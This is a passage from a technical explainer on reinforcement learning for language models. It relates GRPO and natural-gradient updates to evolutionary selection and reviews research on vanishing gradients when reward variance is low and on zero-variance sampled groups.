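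In biological terms, this is one generation of selection in which answer i leaves e^{βr_i} offspring. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger selection.

Differentiating log q_i with respect to β gives r_i minus the average reward under q. This is the replicator equation again, with β in place of time. A natural-gradient update that runs for time β therefore ends at exactly the same distribution as a single reweighting with strength β. Hennes and colleagues state the same equivalence for the discrete replicator equation and Hedge, a much older algorithm that reweights options exponentially.

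As β grows, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance under the current q. If the variance changes little along the way, the total gain is about β times the starting variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\approx\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)$$

With β = 0.5, the probabilities in the example go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.624, 0.229 and 0.147. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.261, a gain of 0.061. The approximation gives 0.055, which is slightly low because the variance rises from 0.11 to 0.136 as the best answer becomes more common. The approximation fails for large β. At β = 10 it gives a gain of 1.1, but the exact gain is 0.793 and the largest possible gain is 0.8.

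Developers may prefer to limit how far each step can move the policy. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, whose work concerns control tasks such as robot manipulation, show that the KL divergence of q from π grows with β at a rate of β times the variance under q. For small β, the divergence is therefore about ½β²Var(r), as it was for a population over a short time. Setting this equal to a KL budget δ and solving for β gives a gain of

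$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(r)=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}}\;\mathrm{Var}(r)=\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, prove this formula for small budgets in a setting where a student model learns from a teacher model. Their score compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next token, but the algebra is the same for a reward.

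In the example, σ is 0.332, so a budget of 0.01 gives a gain of about 0.047, close to the exact figure of 0.048. Doubling the gain takes about four times the budget.

Improvement is roughly proportional to the variance of the reward if developers hold β fixed, and to its standard deviation if they hold the KL budget fixed. Halving every difference in reward therefore cuts the gain to about a quarter in the first case, but only to a half in the second, where β doubles and makes up for part of the loss.

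Giving the ordinary and natural gradients the same KL budget makes the comparison fairer. For any small step, the gain is approximately σ√(2δ) multiplied by the correlation between the rewards and the logit speeds. This correlation is 1 for the natural gradient and, in the example, 0.94 for the ordinary gradient, which would therefore gain 0.044 from the same budget of 0.01. The ordinary gradient's direction is nearly as good, and most of its disadvantage comes from moving more slowly. A higher learning rate would help, but all prompts share one rate. To match the natural gradient, the three-answer prompt would need a rate 3.7 times as high, and the prompt with the 1 percent success rate would need one about fifty times as high.

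### Does the Price equation predict anything?

Frank's 2025 paper extends the comparison to most learning algorithms, using the Price equation. It writes the change in a model's parameters θ as

$$\Delta\theta=Mf+b+\xi$$

and calls this the force-metric-bias law. The force f is usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the step in different directions. The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the current force, such as momentum, and ξ is random noise.

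The derivation starts from a population in which each member has its own parameter value. The selection part of the Price equation is Cov(w, θ), where w is relative fitness. Fitting a line with slope f to fitness as a function of θ turns this covariance into Var(θ) × f. With many parameters, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, M. The transmission part becomes b. If the population then shrinks toward a single point, f becomes the ordinary gradient. M no longer describes variation among members, and the algorithm's designer has to choose it. Plain gradient descent uses the same scale in every direction, the natural gradient uses the inverse Fisher matrix, and Newton's method uses the inverse Hessian.

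Frank's population is a set of alternative parameter vectors, in effect slightly different models. The comparison between reward variance and fitness variance instead treats a set of answers from one model as the population. A typical training run keeps only one parameter vector, so there is no variation among models for selection to act on. The force-metric-bias law shows that selection and gradient methods take similar forms, but it does not by itself show that reward variance determines how fast training proceeds.

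The objection that the Price equation is true by construction applies here too. For a policy, w_i is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Each answer keeps the same reward, so the transmission part is zero and the change in average reward equals Cov(w, r). The equation would hold even for an update that moved all of the best answer's probability to the worst answer. The covariance would be −0.1, and the average reward would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

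Frank accepts that the law, too, is "simply a notational partition" of change. *The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) had earlier described the wider claims of a universal structure as conjectures.

The objection is correct that the Price equation gives no reason to expect training to improve a model. It is weaker against the results for particular updates, because each result adds a rule that determines w from the rewards. The natural gradient makes w_i approximately 1 plus the learning rate times A_i, and exponential reweighting makes it e^{βr_i}/Z. Measurements on a real policy could show either rule to be wrong. The Price equation helps organize such measurements, which researchers have also tried on language models.

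### Shared parameters and linked traits

A language model computes logits only for the next token, using shared weights, and has no separate logit for each complete answer. If the model gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. If each such answer had its own free logit instead of sharing weights with the others, the extra factor of π_i would reduce the ordinary-gradient rate to almost nothing, and the model could hardly learn.

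Sharing also means that reinforcing one answer moves others. After a small ordinary-gradient step with learning rate η, the log-probability of answer y changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\approx\eta\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,A(y')\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y')$$

The dot product is positive when parameter changes that make y′ more probable also make y more probable. An answer can therefore gain or lose probability because of the rewards of similar answers.

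Suppose the policy in the example has only one adjustable parameter, which controls whether it shows its working. The faulty answer and the best answer both show working, so their probabilities rise and fall together. Training discourages showing the working because answers with working get an average reward of 0.125, while the bare total gets 0.5. Under the natural gradient, the probability of the bare total grows at a rate of 30 percent, and the probabilities of both answers with working, including the best one, shrink at 7.5 percent. The average reward still rises, but at a rate of 0.0225 instead of 0.11.

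Raab and colleagues proved that when the parameters cannot produce the changes that the replicator equation requires, the natural gradient gives the closest available match. This is the match with the smallest average squared difference between each answer's actual growth rate and its advantage. In the example, the target rates are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the closest rates that one parameter can produce are −0.075, 0.3 and −0.075.

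The rate of 0.0225 is the variance of these fitted growth rates. In general, the natural gradient raises the average reward at a rate equal to the part of the reward variance that a linear regression on the parameters' effects can explain. Fisher's theorem has the same structure, with gene copies in place of parameters. This may be the most precise parallel between training and evolution, but it applies to the natural gradient, which requires inverting the Fisher matrix. According to Raab and colleagues, the computation this takes grows as about the 2.37th power of the number of parameters. That is far too much for a model with billions of them, so practical versions use approximations.

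Sharing also connects different prompts, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* shows with models built for the purpose. The researchers first trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Each question was labeled A or B. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions but fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions, although the underlying questions were identical. This happened because the training selected Alice, who refuses B questions. A model with 27 billion parameters behaved the same way.

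Breeders see similar effects when they select for one trait and another changes with it, because the same genes affect both or because the genes for each lie close together on a chromosome. But sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, which gradually separates those that merely lie close together. Training has no such regular process for behaviors that depend on the same weights, although a mixture of prompts that rewards one behavior and penalizes the other may separate them.

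### Sampling, drift and mutation

The replicator equation leaves out chance, but training relies on small samples. In the three-answer example, a group of eight samples has a 43 percent chance (0.9^8) of missing the best answer. The update from such a group contains no direct information about that answer, however high its reward would have been.

Genetic drift is random change in the shares of types in a population. Rad and colleagues describe a similar drift in training when a checker passes right and wrong answers equally often. But genetic drift continues when all types are equally fit, because some individuals leave more offspring by luck, whereas GRPO without a KL penalty makes no update from a group with equal rewards. The policy can drift only if rewards within a group differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. The scale of genetic drift also depends on population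 size, while the scale of the noise in training depends on the learning rate as well as the number of samples.

Selection alone cannot create new types, which in evolution come from mutation. Raab and colleagues note that under the replicator equation, a type with zero probability remains at zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that if a starting language model cannot produce a correct answer to a prompt, reinforcement learning on that prompt has nothing to amplify.

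A language model has no exact counterpart to mutation. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every possible answer has some chance of appearing, even if that chance is too small to matter in practice. Shared parameters can also raise the probability of an answer the model has never sampled, if it resembles answers that scored well. Raab and colleagues point out that a policy with shared parameters can bring back options that selection had eliminated. Like mutation, this makes new answers available to selection. But mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, whereas the spread of probability to similar answers depends on the rewards. This spread may favor good answers the model has not yet tried, or bad ones that superficially resemble good ones.

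### Optimizers and rewards that depend on the group

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides the step for each parameter by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If every gradient became ten times smaller, Adam's steps would soon return to almost their previous size. A drop in reward variance across all prompts therefore need not slow the change in parameters by the same factor. Rescaling each parameter separately can also change the direction of the step.

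Adam also has momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous ones. The policy can therefore keep changing for a while after its answers have all begun to receive equal rewards. Standard selection has no momentum, and *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* adds it to the replicator equation. Frank's law can include Adam, with the rescaling in M and the momentum in b, but only because the law does not fix the form of either.

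The comparison has so far assumed that each answer has a fixed reward. Developers sometimes also reward an answer for differing from the others in its group, to keep the model from repeating itself. The replicator equation allows for such rewards, but GRPO then stops following the gradient of the average reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that subtracting the group mean then changes the objective. The expected update favors an answer for its own reward minus its average effect on the rewards of the others in its group, so an answer can gain by lowering the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues compare this to selection in small populations, where an individual can benefit from harming its rivals.

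With two answers per group, a bonus for being different has no effect, because both answers receive the same bonus and subtracting the group's average reward removes it. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the range of human opinion on survey questions, using two answers per question. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

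## Does low reward variance make the gradient vanish in a real language model?

For any single prompt, low reward variance forces the exact gradient to be small, and a short argument proves it. Let μ(x) be the average reward for prompt x, A(y) the advantage of answer y, and u(y) the gradient ∇log π(y | x). The gradient of μ is the average of A times u over the policy's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of that average:

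$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\mu(x)\|=\big\|\mathbb{E}[A\,u]\big\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}\;=\;\sigma(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}$$

The average squared advantage is the reward variance, so its square root is the standard deviation σ(x).

The other factor depends on the network. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so u is a sum over tokens too. Each token contributes the Jacobian (a table of how much each logit changes when each parameter changes) multiplied by a vector of length at most 2. Let γ be the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector, at any point in any answer. An answer of L tokens then has ‖u‖ ≤ 2Lγ, which gives

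$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\mu(x)\|\le 2L\gamma\,\sigma(x)$$

For a given network and answer length, halving σ halves the largest gradient that the prompt can produce.

### The 2023 theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, an earlier paper by the lead author of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a similar bound by another route. For rewards between −1 and 1,

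$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\mu(x)\|\le 6L\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

with L, γ and σ as before. The proof divides the answers at a threshold c. By Chebyshev's inequality, answers whose reward is more than c from the average have a combined probability of at most σ²/c², so they add at most 4Lγσ²/c² to the gradient. The remaining answers add at most 2Lγc. Setting c to σ^{2/3} makes both terms multiples of σ^{2/3}, and they sum to the bound.

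The exponent of 2/3 comes from this method of proof and doesn't reflect anything special about training. The Cauchy–Schwarz version gives a tighter bound when σ is small. At σ = 0.01, it limits the gradient to 0.02Lγ, while the theorem's bound is 0.28Lγ.

Neither bound includes the average reward. A prompt whose answers all score 0.2 produces as little gradient as one whose answers all score 0.9, although the first has much more room to improve.

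Razin and colleagues extend the theorem to PPO, which takes several steps from one batch of answers before sampling new ones. PPO limits these steps by clipping the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, so that the ratio counts only within a distance δ of 1. The bound becomes

$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\mu_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x)\|\le 6L\gamma\Big(\sigma(x)^{2/3}+\frac{2}{\delta}\,\mathrm{TV}\Big)$$

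where μ_PPO is PPO's clipped objective for the prompt and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities since the batch began. TV is zero at the first step of each batch, so the original bound applies there. The guarantee weakens quickly after that. With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.01, a TV of only 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bracket, about twice as much as the term containing σ.

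Adam does not solve the problem, because both bounds apply to the expected gradient for one prompt, whereas Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch. If one prompt contributes a gradient of length 1 and another a gradient of length 0.01, the second prompt's share is just as small after rescaling.

Pass-or-fail rewards allow an exact formula. Let p be the success rate, and let ū₊ and ū₋ be the averages of u over passing and failing answers. The gradient of p is pū₊, and u averages zero over all answers, so

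$$\nabla_\theta\,p=p(1-p)\,(\bar u_{+}-\bar u_{-})$$

The factor p(1−p) is the reward variance, so when successes are rare, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the variance, faster than either bound requires.

### Policies that are nearly certain

Researchers already knew a special case of this problem. A softmax policy that almost always gives the same answer has almost no reward variance and almost no gradient, even if that answer is poor.

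*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies for a choice among three answers. Mei and Osband (2026) return to the example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Both policies initially give the worst answer 94 percent of the time. The policy that starts with a 5 percent probability on the best answer and 1 percent on the middle one is close to the optimum after 100 steps. The other policy starts with those two probabilities swapped, and training takes over 7,000 steps, even with exact gradients.

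The initial reward variance is nearly the same in both cases, 0.044 and 0.038. The cases differ because the more common of the two good answers becomes dominant first. When that is the middle answer, the policy soon earns a reward of 0.9 almost every time, so its reward variance collapses, and the best answer is too rare to gain probability quickly. Initial reward variance is therefore a poor predictor of how long the whole run will take.

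Mei and Osband explain that the worst answer prolongs the delay by pulling the average reward below 0.9, which gives the middle answer a positive advantage. The middle answer's probability is near 1, so it barely slows the rise of that answer's logit, while the best answer's logit rises in proportion to a tiny probability. Near this point, the best answer's logit grows faster than the middle answer's only if the best answer is at least four times as probable as the worst one.

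Learning can be much slower when a problem involves a series of decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proved that convergence can take exponential time even with exact gradients. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described another cause of plateaus. An agent's behavior determines the data it learns from, so an agent with shared parameters may learn one thing at a time, with a plateau before each.

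A policy can also plateau when it is far from certain. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that a softmax policy that starts with equal probabilities can keep performing poorly for a number of steps proportional to the number of options. If only one of 1,000 equally likely answers is correct, the policy is as uncertain as possible, yet the reward variance is only about 0.001.

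This case is closer to language models, which, as Razin and colleagues note, rarely put nearly all their probability on one output. A model can write many different answers to the same prompt and get the same low reward for all of them.

### Tests on GPT-2 and T5

Razin and colleagues measured how often this happens on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They trained GPT-2 on two of them and T5-base, a similarly early model, on the other five. For each model, they used PPO and, separately, supervised training on reference answers. They estimated each prompt's reward variance from ten answers.

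Three datasets had many prompts with both low reward variance and low average reward: NarrativeQA (questions about a passage), ToTTo (describing a table in a sentence) and CommonGen (writing text under given constraints). Before fine-tuning, the models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so their answers all received similarly low rewards.

The table gives average rewards on the training data. The correlations are between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of the change in its average reward during training.

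| Dataset | Reward before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Correlation, reinforcement learning | Correlation, supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
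| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning changed rewards mainly on prompts whose rewards were more varied at the start, while supervised training changed them regardless of initial variance. On IMDB, where the task is to continue film reviews, the correlation between how varied a prompt's rewards were at the start and how much they changed was 0.72 for both methods. Most low-variance prompts there already had high rewards, so neither method could improve them much. A high correlation under reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show by itself that small gradients held training back, and the comparison with supervised training is more informative.

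Reinforcement learning fell furthest behind supervised training on the three datasets with many low-variance prompts. But the comparison favors supervised training, because only supervised training shows the model the reference answers, and the rewards on six of the seven datasets measure overlap with those answers. Reinforcement learning could also have failed because ten or a hundred samples rarely include a good answer. This exploration problem would remain even if the exact gradient were large.

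### Exact gradients

Razin and colleagues ruled out poor exploration with classification tasks, where the only possible answers are a few labels. The reward of every label is known, so they could compute the gradient exactly without sampling.

They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and pairs of sentences graded for similarity (STS-B). In the first stage, they trained each model to spread its probability evenly over five of the ten labels for each image, or three of the six for each sentence pair. They then chose one label per example as correct, with a reward of 1, and gave all the others −1. For a tenth of the examples, the correct label was one left out of the first stage. The model almost never chose that label, so nearly all its choices earned −1 and the reward variance was close to zero.

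Reinforcement learning with exact gradients solved the other examples but made little progress on the low-variance ones, even after 5,000 passes through the data. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on both kinds. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made reinforcement learning even worse on the low-variance examples. These results are the best evidence in the 2023 paper that small gradients are enough to stall training, because exact gradients take every possible answer into account, so a failure to sample good answers can't explain the result.

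In another version, wrong labels on the low-variance examples earned 0.5 instead of −1, so that the average reward started high. Reinforcement learning still stalled. This test is weaker than it seems, because the change also cut the difference in reward between right and wrong labels from 2 to 0.5, which by itself makes the gradient four times smaller.

For linear models, Razin and colleagues proved that the time until the correct label becomes the most probable grows at least in proportion to 1/σ² under reinforcement learning, but at most in proportion to log(1/σ) under supervised training. They assumed that the examples do not interfere with one another, that all wrong labels start out equally probable, and that the learning rate is very small.

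When the equations are solved for ten labels, reinforcement learning takes about 100 times as long as supervised training if the correct label starts at a probability of 0.001, and about 700 times as long if it starts at 0.0001.

Supervised training follows the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, while reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p. Since ∇p = p∇log p, the reinforcement learning gradient is the supervised gradient scaled down by p.

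### Attempted cures

Three of the four remedies that Razin and colleagues tried on NarrativeQA gave a lower average training reward than the 0.101 that PPO reached with its default settings. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 gave between 0.012 and 0.053. A higher rate, like Adam's rescaling, enlarges every prompt's contribution equally. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, gave at most 0.077, and a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, gave at most 0.080. Both methods spread probability over an enormous number of possible answers, nearly all of them useless.

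The remaining remedy was a warm-up of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It raised the final reward to 0.537.

Most of that gain came from the warm-up. Supervised training alone reached 0.493, so reinforcement learning added only about 0.044. On ToTTo, reinforcement learning added about 0.037 after a warm-up, less than the 0.071 it added without one, although the warmed-up model had less room to improve. The full warm-up results are therefore little evidence of whether reinforcement learning had become more effective.

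After a supervised warm-up with only 1 percent of the labeled inputs and 40 percent of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96 percent of the reward it achieved after the full warm-up. The lightly trained model began reinforcement learning with a noticeably lower reward than the fully trained one, and reinforcement learning closed almost all of the gap. The small warm-up also greatly reduced the number of low-variance prompts. These results fit the theory well, but the warm-up also taught the model what the task was, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the change in variance.

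### Newer models

The 2023 experiments used small models and no reward models trained on human preferences. Later studies found the same stall in larger models with verifiable rewards, mostly on tasks that the model never solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the starting model.

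In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested whether better algorithms help when a model earns no reward. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, which the model could not do. A variant of GRPO failed, as expected. So did three methods designed for hard problems: two that reward individual steps and one that encourages varied answers. One of the step-based methods judges a step by whether it raises the chance of success when the model continues from there. No continuation succeeded, so its step rewards were all zero too.

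The model did learn the task when the researchers kept the same algorithm but made half the training examples easier, using graphs with five branches of five nodes. The easier graphs produced the gradient, and because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of graph, it also improved on the hard ones. Low reward variance on a prompt prevents the model from learning much from that prompt, but the model may still get better at it by training on others.

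Partial credit can also create variance. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming puzzles in an invented language. The model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the fraction of test cases passed let the model improve, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one in 10,000 programs passing every test.

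When Sun and colleagues then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100 percent. They attribute the jump to the model discovering the key strategy. Slow growth from a very low success rate would also produce a similar curve, because the gradient grows as successes become more common.

### Is variance the cause, or the objective?

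*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms the 2023 findings but challenges the usual explanation for them. The researchers trained a classifier on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. Starting from a low success rate, the standard policy gradient made no meaningful progress even with very many samples per image, while ordinary supervised training improved steadily.

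The paper attributes the small gradient to the objective of maximizing the average success rate. Maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate instead multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/p, where p is the prompt's success rate, and this cancels the factor of p that makes the gradient small. GRPO partly offsets that factor by dividing by the standard deviation, which multiplies the gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)). At a success rate of 1 percent, the gradient has length 0.01‖ū₊‖ under the standard objective, about 0.1‖ū₊‖ under GRPO and ‖ū₊‖ under the logarithmic objective.

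The MaxRL algorithm approximates the logarithmic objective by dividing the usual update by the fraction of sampled answers that succeed. On ImageNet, it came close to supervised training when given enough samples, even though it learned from the same rare successes as the standard method. In a maze task, MaxRL with four attempts per maze outperformed a standard method with 128. In measurements on individual math problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MaxRL produced larger gradients on problems with success rates near zero, while GRPO's gradients were not concentrated on those problems.

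These results show that under some objectives, the gradient need not be small when reward variance is low. The bounds apply to the gradient of the average reward, and an algorithm can follow a different gradient. But MaxRL's update is still zero unless the sample includes at least one success. A sample of 128 attempts includes one about 72 percent of the time when the success rate is 1 percent, but only about 1 percent of the time when the success rate is 0.01 percent.

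Mei and Osband change the update differently, giving less weight to rare answers with negative advantages. In their analysis, the strictest version, which ignores negative advantages entirely, keeps the policy from getting stuck near a poor answer. The proof assumes that each answer has its own logit, and they give a counterexample in which shared parameters make the method get stuck. The method still recovered faster than the standard gradient when they trained a neural network on MNIST images from bad starting points.

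### Large gradients that do not help

The bounds are upper limits, so high reward variance does not guarantee a large gradient. In the exact formula for pass-or-fail rewards, the variance multiplies the difference between ū₊ and ū₋, which is zero in the earlier example of a judge who tosses a coin.

A large gradient may not be useful either. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with GRPO on several tasks at once in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for harder math, yet arithmetic improved least during the second half of training. In another run, programming had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains.

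Within a task, larger advantages usually came with larger gradients, as the Cauchy–Schwarz argument would suggest, but this relationship disappeared across tasks. The factor that depends on the network can differ greatly between tasks, so reward variance alone doesn't determine which task has the larger gradient. Measured gradients also include sampling noise, which increases their size without improving the model.

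Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter model on math, it fell from 69.7 to 66.0 percent.

Prakash and Buvanesh found a more extreme case in their graph task, where they used stronger models to judge each step. This gave 50 to 60 percent of the steps a nonzero advantage, so the model being trained had something to learn from, but it often ended up repeating the same characters or words and never solved the task. They suspect that the steps that helped the stronger models were of little use to the weaker one.

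## When does a group-relative update stall?

The gradient bounds apply to the exact gradient, which averages over every answer a policy could give, but GRPO computes its update from a small sampled group. If all the answers in that group receive the same reward, the reward-driven update is zero, even when the exact gradient is not.

### Why a zero-variance group gives no update

Suppose all G answers receive the same reward c, which may be 0, 1 or any other number. Their mean is also c, so every answer's deviation from the mean is c − c = 0. The standard deviation, calculated from those deviations, is 0 too. With the usual small constant ε in the denominator, the advantage of answer i is

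$$A_i=\frac{c-c}{0+\varepsilon}=0$$

The update averages the answers' gradients, each multiplied by its advantage, so it is zero as well:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=0$$

A group-relative update stalls when every answer in a group gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage collapse. Eight different mistakes with the same reward have the same effect as eight copies of one mistake. Taking several steps from the same batch doesn't help, because the PPO-style clipped ratio is still multiplied by an advantage of zero.

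When every response in a group gets the same reward, only terms that do not compare rewards, such as a KL penalty in the loss, can still change the policy. Even the penalty has no effect at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical and the divergence is therefore at its minimum. He and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their zero-variance groups contributed nothing to the update.

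Some methods penalize distance from the policy that generated the current batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that zero-variance groups then begin to affect the update on later passes over the batch. By then, other groups have moved the shared parameters, and the penalty pulls the policy partway back. This pull can usefully limit how far one batch moves the policy, but it doesn't indicate which answers are better.

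*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 prompts but did learn from training on 1,000. With eight prompts per step, the model saw each of the 30 prompts about 80 times in 300 steps. The paper suggests that most groups soon had equal rewards, for example because the model refused a harmful request all eight times. Eight unsafe answers with equal rewards would also have provided no learning signal. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how many groups had zero reward variance.

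### The chance of a mixed group

With a pass-or-fail reward, a group produces a reward-driven update only if it is mixed, meaning that it contains at least one success and one failure. If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G. These outcomes exclude each other, so

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate p | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
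|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is symmetric in successes and failures, so a prompt that the policy solves 99 percent of the time is as likely to produce a mixed group as one it solves 1 percent of the time.

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no sampling method can create a gradient when the success rate is exactly zero. At a success rate of 1 percent, the policy has some reward variance, but about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no successes and so show none of it. Drawing more samples would eventually produce a success.

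*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many samples that takes. If the policy keeps answering until it has produced both a success and a failure, the expected number of answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

A group-relative update stalls when every answer in the group gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If rewards are binary and each answer independently succeeds with probability p, the policy needs 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average to produce both a success and a failure. The denominator, p(1 − p), is the reward variance. The policy therefore needs three answers on average at a success rate of 50 percent, about 10 at 10 percent and about 100 at 1 percent.

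A single group is weak evidence of whether reward variance is truly zero or the sample just missed it. At any success rate below about 31 percent, eight failures in a row have more than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Even 64 failures in a row have more than a 5 percent chance at a success rate of 4.5 percent.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate how often groups of answers have zero reward variance in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems. Llama-3.1-8B had attempted each problem 64 times, and they used the share of correct attempts as p, the chance of a correct answer. They calculated from p that, on average, 44 percent of groups of eight would have zero variance. The figure falls to 32 percent with 16 answers per group and 17 percent with 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent,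 which supports the calculation.

The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 percent of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2 percent. Bay and Yearick assume that no group size would give mixed results on this combined 11.2 percent, but some of these problems probably would with more attempts. Even if none did, they would account for only about a quarter of the zero-variance groups of eight. The rest come from problems on which the model's results varied across the 64 attempts, though often only slightly.

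### Zero-variance groups in actual runs

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight answers per group. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8 percent produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.0 percent in the middle and 61.8 percent late in the run. The model generated more than 46 million tokens in these groups, whose rewards gave it no learning signal.

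*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher rate of prompts with no reward variance in models that call external tools, such as a search service or a calendar. Only about 20 percent of prompts produced rewards that varied, both for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on single-turn tasks and for Qwen3-4B trained on multi-turn conversations. The researchers had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model, so filtering before training was not enough to prevent the problem.

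The share of useful prompts also changed during training, because prompts switched between having varied and uniform rewards. Prompts that the model had fully solved, meaning every answer was correct, usually stayed solved in the next pass through the data. During most of training, the chance of this was above 80 percent for single-turn tasks and above 90 percent for conversations. Liu and colleagues used this pattern to skip recently solved prompts.

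As the policy improves, groups in which every answer fails become less common and groups in which every answer succeeds become more common, so the combined number can rise or fall. *Target Policy Optimization* reports the fall in failing groups on a task with rare rewards, and *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open training system, reports that the number of fully solved prompts keeps rising. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) focuses mainly on the start of training, when nearly every answer to a hard prompt may fail, and uses a baseline computed from past rewards on similar prompts.

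*DAPO* points out that zero-variance groups also shrink the batch's average gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. At the average rate of such groups in Yu and colleagues' run, a batch of 64 groups would contain only about 26 with any reward variance. An optimizer such as Adam can make up for the smaller gradient, but not for the missing information. Relative to its size, an average over 26 similar groups is about 1.6 times as noisy as one over 64.

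### Does the collapse rate predict how well training works?

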